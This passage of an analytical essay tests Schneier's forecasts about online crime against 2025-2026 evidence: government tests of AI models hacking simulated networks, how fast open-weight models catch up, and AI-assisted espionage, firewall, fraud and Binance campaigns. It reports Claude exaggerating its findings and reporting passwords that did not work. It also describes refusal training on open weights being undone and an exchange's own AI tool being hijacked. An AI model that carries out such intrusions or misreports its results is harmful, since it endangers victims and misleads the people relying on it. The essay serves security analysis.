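Later results make that much harder to maintain. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke through in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Fang and colleagues assumed an analyst costs $50 an hour, so a person would have to finish the job in an hour to match that price.

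A real company would be a harder target than Zero Energy in some respects, since no security team was watching Zero Energy and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict what ordinary customers can do with these models. In AISI's earlier test networks, the attacker starts with a foothold inside, which a real attacker might first have to get by phishing. The phishing trial ends when the target clicks, so neither it nor the network tests measure the cost of a complete attack.

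Still, the ability extends beyond artificial networks. In another AISI project, a model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user of a misconfigured cloud system could reach other users' data. The search cost less than £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem.

These experiments provide less evidence about skill than about cost. The most direct test of Schneier's claim that AI gives people ability without skill would give novices the same hacking task with and without a model. Tests of agents provide indirect evidence, because the agent works without human help once it has started. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the tokens an agent could use brought roughly the same extra progress, with no sign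 of levelling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the operator.

Someone running an agent can therefore often get further by spending more, which a script kiddie could not do. The person running the agent still has to obtain a capable model, connect it to the right software and choose a target. Specialists did all this before the tests, so an agent's score doesn't measure whether a novice would find it easy.

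### How quickly hacking ability reaches open models

Technique propagation depends largely on when a capable model becomes available for anyone to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with the closed models that had reached the same level earlier. In mid-2026 the open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks four months after Opus 4.6 was released. In The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old.

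The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months.

The gap depends heavily on the task, so a single number of months is a poor summary of it. In July CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. K3 completed The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. But on average K3 reached step 17, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

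These comparisons contradict Schneier's claim that smaller open models are as good as the leading companies' models. Even the open models that come closest are not small. K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, and most people do not own a computer that could run it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year, but that estimate was for general ability. The comparisons tested models one at a time, so they don't show whether small models do better in groups.

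Schneier's claim that monitoring by AI companies delays criminals by a few months at best is better supported. If the lag stays at six to seven months, a criminal whom OpenAI or Anthropic turns away should have an open model that can solve Zero Energy by about the middle of 2027. The wait could be longer, because AISI warns that its past measurements don't predict how soon open models will repeat the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, went further than Schneier and argued in June that open models had already made the debate about restricting access to Mythos moot. K3 failed on all 41 browser flaws a month later, which suggests that restricting Mythos was still keeping some capability from attackers.

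Waiting can also save the attacker money. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's open V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents, or about 1/45 as much. The saving applies only to tasks the open model can do reliably, and V4-Pro did much worse in The Last Ones than on short tasks.

A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that people with the weights can often undo that training easily. In the joint test, K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

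Moonshot tried a different approach with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81%, and K3 had solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore undid about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Most of the remaining improvement presumably came from better general programming ability, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model worse at the work its customers want.

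A missing ability should be harder to restore than one blocked by a refusal, so the removal may last longer than K3's safeguards. But it does little to limit what attackers can get, because they can instead download DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot.

AISI regards the months before open models catch up as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws in their software. But publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The delay in patching that worried Schneier can therefore endanger even people who update promptly.

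## What recorded attacks and losses show

### Before language models

Attack tools spread by copying, much as Schneier described. In May 2000, a few months before *Secrets and Lies* came out, a programmer in Manila released ILOVEYOU, a worm that emailed itself to everyone in each victim's address book. It reached millions of computers within days. Its code was readable text, so other people altered it and sent their own versions. Prosecutors in the Philippines dropped the charges against him because the country had no law against what he had done.

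In 2016 three Americans built Mirai, a program that took over Internet-connected cameras and routers by trying about 60 factory-set passwords. At its peak it controlled some 600,000 devices. One of the three posted the code on a hacking forum that autumn, and strangers were soon running copies. Copies were still running after all three men pleaded guilty in 2017.

Copying also became a business. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how sellers of attack tools ended up spending much of their time helping customers run them, and found it more profitable to rent out the finished service. Customers no longer had to download anything, and some services employed low-paid staff with almost no technical skill.

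However, no currency collapsed in a week. Most electronic money is a balance in a bank's records, and a thief can't duplicate it by copying a file. The closest case to Schneier's scenario happened in August 2010, when someone used a flaw in Bitcoin's software to create 184 billion coins in a system designed to allow only 21 million. Developers released a fix within hours, and the network discarded the counterfeit coins. This was easier because Bitcoin was then a hobbyists' project.

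The WannaCry worm of May 2017 had all three traits but earned its operators little. It used an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency and encrypted more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The operators collected roughly $140,000 in ransom, or about 70 cents per computer. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, and a researcher stopped the worm on its first day by registering a web address that its code checked. The damage was far greater than the ransom, with English hospitals alone cancelling an estimated 19,000 appointments.

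Hughes and his co-authors think dull work, such as administration, dealing with customers and turning stolen access into cash, often keeps cybercrime from growing. They also point to competition, which Herley and Florêncio compared to overfishing. Faster copying of techniques doesn't remove either limit.

### Two campaigns that used AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes was working for the Chinese state used the company's Claude model to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

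Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Automation saved skilled labour on each target, which is closer to what Schneier and others later expected of AI. It did not have to make up for a tiny success rate, as it does in his one-in-100,000 scam, because a handful of the 30 attempts succeeded.

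Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Checking them takes skill, which is a reason to doubt that a novice could have run the operation.

The attackers had targets in several countries but depended on a service run by an American company, Anthropic. The company could watch them work, and over ten days it closed their accounts as it identified them.

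As for propagation, the group relied mostly on open-source tools made for security testers and built the software that let Claude operate them. Anthropic expects less experienced groups to mount similar attacks, but it doesn't report that anyone else obtained this software.

Critics objected that Anthropic had published none of the network addresses, file signatures or logs that other defenders would need to check its account or look for the same attackers. Another objection, from a rebuttal that Hughes and his co-authors cite, was that the attacks often failed and the gains in efficiency probably mattered little. The failure rate seems the weaker objection, because a spy agency that can attack 30 organisations cheaply may be content with a few successes. The missing evidence is harder to excuse, since Anthropic has a commercial interest in how capable Claude appears.

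A second campaign is a better test of whether AI gives people ability without skill. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium skill, probably motivated by money. Between January 11 and February 18, the attackers got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, about 15 a day. They used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write software. Amazon's security team, which found the attackers' files on a public server, thought such a volume and variety of tools would normally indicate a well-resourced team of developers.

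The attackers needed little AI to break in. They tried common passwords on firewalls whose owners had left the login page open to the Internet and required no second proof of identity. Mirai had taken over about 1,000 times as many devices with the same basic method. AI probably helped the attackers more once they were inside. At several organisations they stole complete databases of login credentials and targeted the backup servers, which criminals often disable before they deploy ransomware.

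The attackers had trouble whenever a network differed from the AI's plan. They could not exploit patched software or work out why an attack had failed, and they moved on to easier targets. They were still script kiddies in Schneier's sense, although AI wrote custom scripts for them. AWS does not report that they deployed ransomware or made any money, so it is unclear whether the campaign was profitable.

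Both campaigns took place before April 2026, when a model first completed AISI's simulated company network. A newer agent might get past obstacles that stopped the Russian speakers.

Reports of AI-assisted attacks have since multiplied. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 group labels for one misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. In *Tracking Incidents of Hacking Using AI Tools*, Schneier (2026) pointed readers to a running list of incidents by the security writer Daniel Miessler. Such lists cannot show how common these attacks are. Each AI company sees only its own users, nobody monitors a criminal who runs an open model on his own computer, and a list may grow partly because companies are looking harder.

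### Fraud losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports from fraud victims in the United States, recorded losses of $20.877 billion in 2025. Its report for that year was the first with a section on AI. According to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), 22,364 complaints involved AI, with losses of $893 million. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives the total number of complaints as 1,008,597, so AI was involved in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

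Complaints of all kinds rose by about 149,000 from 2024. Those involving AI would account for only 15% of the increase even if all of them were additional.

The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that involved AI and $21,000 overall. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses. Such scams tend to take large sums with or without AI, so the higher average does not mean that AI makes a scam twice as lucrative.

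The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low. Victims can only report AI that they notice, and they are more likely to notice a cloned voice or a fake video than an email that a model wrote. Some people may blame AI for scams that didn't use it, but this error is probably smaller.

Many victims never file a complaint. The Consumer Federation of America estimated the true losses from online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, over seven times the FBI's figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's. The federation seems to have multiplied both FBI figures by the same factor, so its estimate is not independent evidence of AI's share of the losses.

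The FBI's breakdown by type of crime fits the economic argument better. Investment scams, fraudulent business emails and fake technical support cost victims $13.7 billion, about two-thirds of the total, compared with $282 million for credit card and cheque fraud. Victims of the first three usually send the money themselves, so the thieves have less need of money mules.

These are also the crimes in which Schneier and Raghavan expected chatbots to replace human labour. By August 2026 this had not happened on a large scale, judging by a study that Ariana Mirian, a co-founder of BeeSafe AI, presented at a hacker conference. According to SC Media's *Talk to the LLM*, her company's AI posed as potential victims in more than 1,000 conversations with scammers. The conversations lasted seven or eight days on average, and the scammers typically asked for money after about 60 exchanges. Mirian found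 that most of the scammers were still people and that they used little AI, apparently because the gangs could use forced labour instead.

Her method is itself some evidence for the forecast. Her chatbots kept up a deception for a week at a time, which makes it harder to argue that a model can't sustain such a conversation. But scammers are probably easier to fool than people asked for their savings by a stranger, because scammers want to believe they have found a victim.

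### Whether offenders adopt AI

Hughes and his co-authors collected 97,895 discussions related to AI from an archive at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which holds more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. The discussions date from the month ChatGPT appeared to December 2025, and the team closely analysed about 3,200 of them.

Novices got little out of AI. People who couldn't program didn't know what to ask for and couldn't tell when the model's code was wrong. Skilled users saved some time, mostly on ordinary programming they would otherwise have done with the help of web searches. AI also had little to add for beginners because attacks had already been copied, and someone who can download or rent a working attack has no reason to build one with a chatbot.

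Sellers advertised chatbots built for crime, but forum users mostly reported that these were not very useful. The apparent makers of one withdrew it and admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". From late 2024, users also complained that the safeguards of mainstream models were becoming harder to get around. The open models they could run themselves were slower and much worse. Hughes and his co-authors concluded that safeguards were hindering novices, but open models have since improved a great deal.

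As Schneier's reasoning about automation would predict, AI caught on in schemes that were already automated and earned very little per attempt, such as spam websites that collect advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams. However, many of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work. Participants complained that there were too many competitors and that potential victims had grown suspicious. Some recommended going back to personal conversations and charging more for them, the opposite of what automation should encourage.

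Forums are a poor guide to professional gangs and government hackers, who have little reason to discuss their methods there. Hughes and his co-authors argue that if AI tools worked well, sellers would advertise them and users would boast. This argument is persuasive for tools people want to sell, but less so for a method that makes money only while few people know it.

From January 2026, researchers at Sophos saw more advertisements for AI specialists on criminal forums, though only a limited number of offenders used generative AI for deception. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026*, published that June, reported that criminals mainly used AI to speed up routine tasks and had not taken up autonomous hacking as expected. Both companies sell protection and could gain from alarming conclusions, which makes their restrained findings somewhat more credible. The advertisements also suggest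 that the skill to use AI well for crime is still scarce.

### More flaws, and more attacks on them

AI has had a clearer effect on the discovery of software flaws. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that authorised organisations added more than 100,000 newly reported flaws to CVE, a public catalogue, between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The figures come from the security company VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the share attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

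A steady share means that attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws, because the total has about doubled. VulnCheck's count stood at 100,222 on November 13, and 1.4% of that is about 1,400. Another count puts the total for 2025 at 48,150, and 1.4% of that is about 670.

But counts of exploited flaws vary widely. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several public lists, counted 674 newly listed exploited flaws in the same eight months. It warns against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number published, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which inflates the number published. The 1.4% is therefore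 a poor measure of how dangerous a typical flaw is, though the number of exploited flaws still appears to be rising.

It is less certain that AI caused the additional attacks. Google's researchers think attackers may be using models mainly to study patches and published exploits, and less to discover unknown flaws. In July a VulnCheck researcher judged that AI was helping to find flaws more than to exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

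But the two activities are connected. In one of Google's examples, a security company's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within the week.

Attackers were even quicker with OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck set up decoy copies in seven countries after it published a batch of flaws on November 8. The first attacks came the next day. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from just 12 Internet addresses. These attacks show automation and action at a distance as Schneier described them in 2000, and the attackers may not have needed AI. None of the flaws had appeared in the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities by early December,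 so official lists can miss even flaws that are attacked often.

AI also hinders the spread of attack techniques by producing fake exploits. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. Fake exploits written by AI had become common for well-known flaws. Many of the projects his team rejected contained no exploit at all, so a script kiddie who downloads one gains no ability from it.

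Defenders have found flaws much faster than they have fixed them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% were marked as fixed. Some of the others may be recent, or their maintainers may have fixed them without updating the ledger. Even so, the numbers support Schneier's view that AI is better at finding flaws than at patching them.

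### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, seven times the losses the FBI recorded from all AI-related complaints in 2025. The FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews, and the hijacking of one of the exchange's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

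Of Schneier's three traits, only action at a distance contributed much to this theft. The attackers concentrated on one victim, and nobody else could repeat their months of preparation by downloading a file. Herley's account of the targeted attacker fits better, because a large exchange is easy to identify and worth far more than an ordinary victim. The attackers stood to gain billions of dollars, so a skilled team's wages were a trivial cost, and a model that did the same work for free would hardly have made the theft more profitable.
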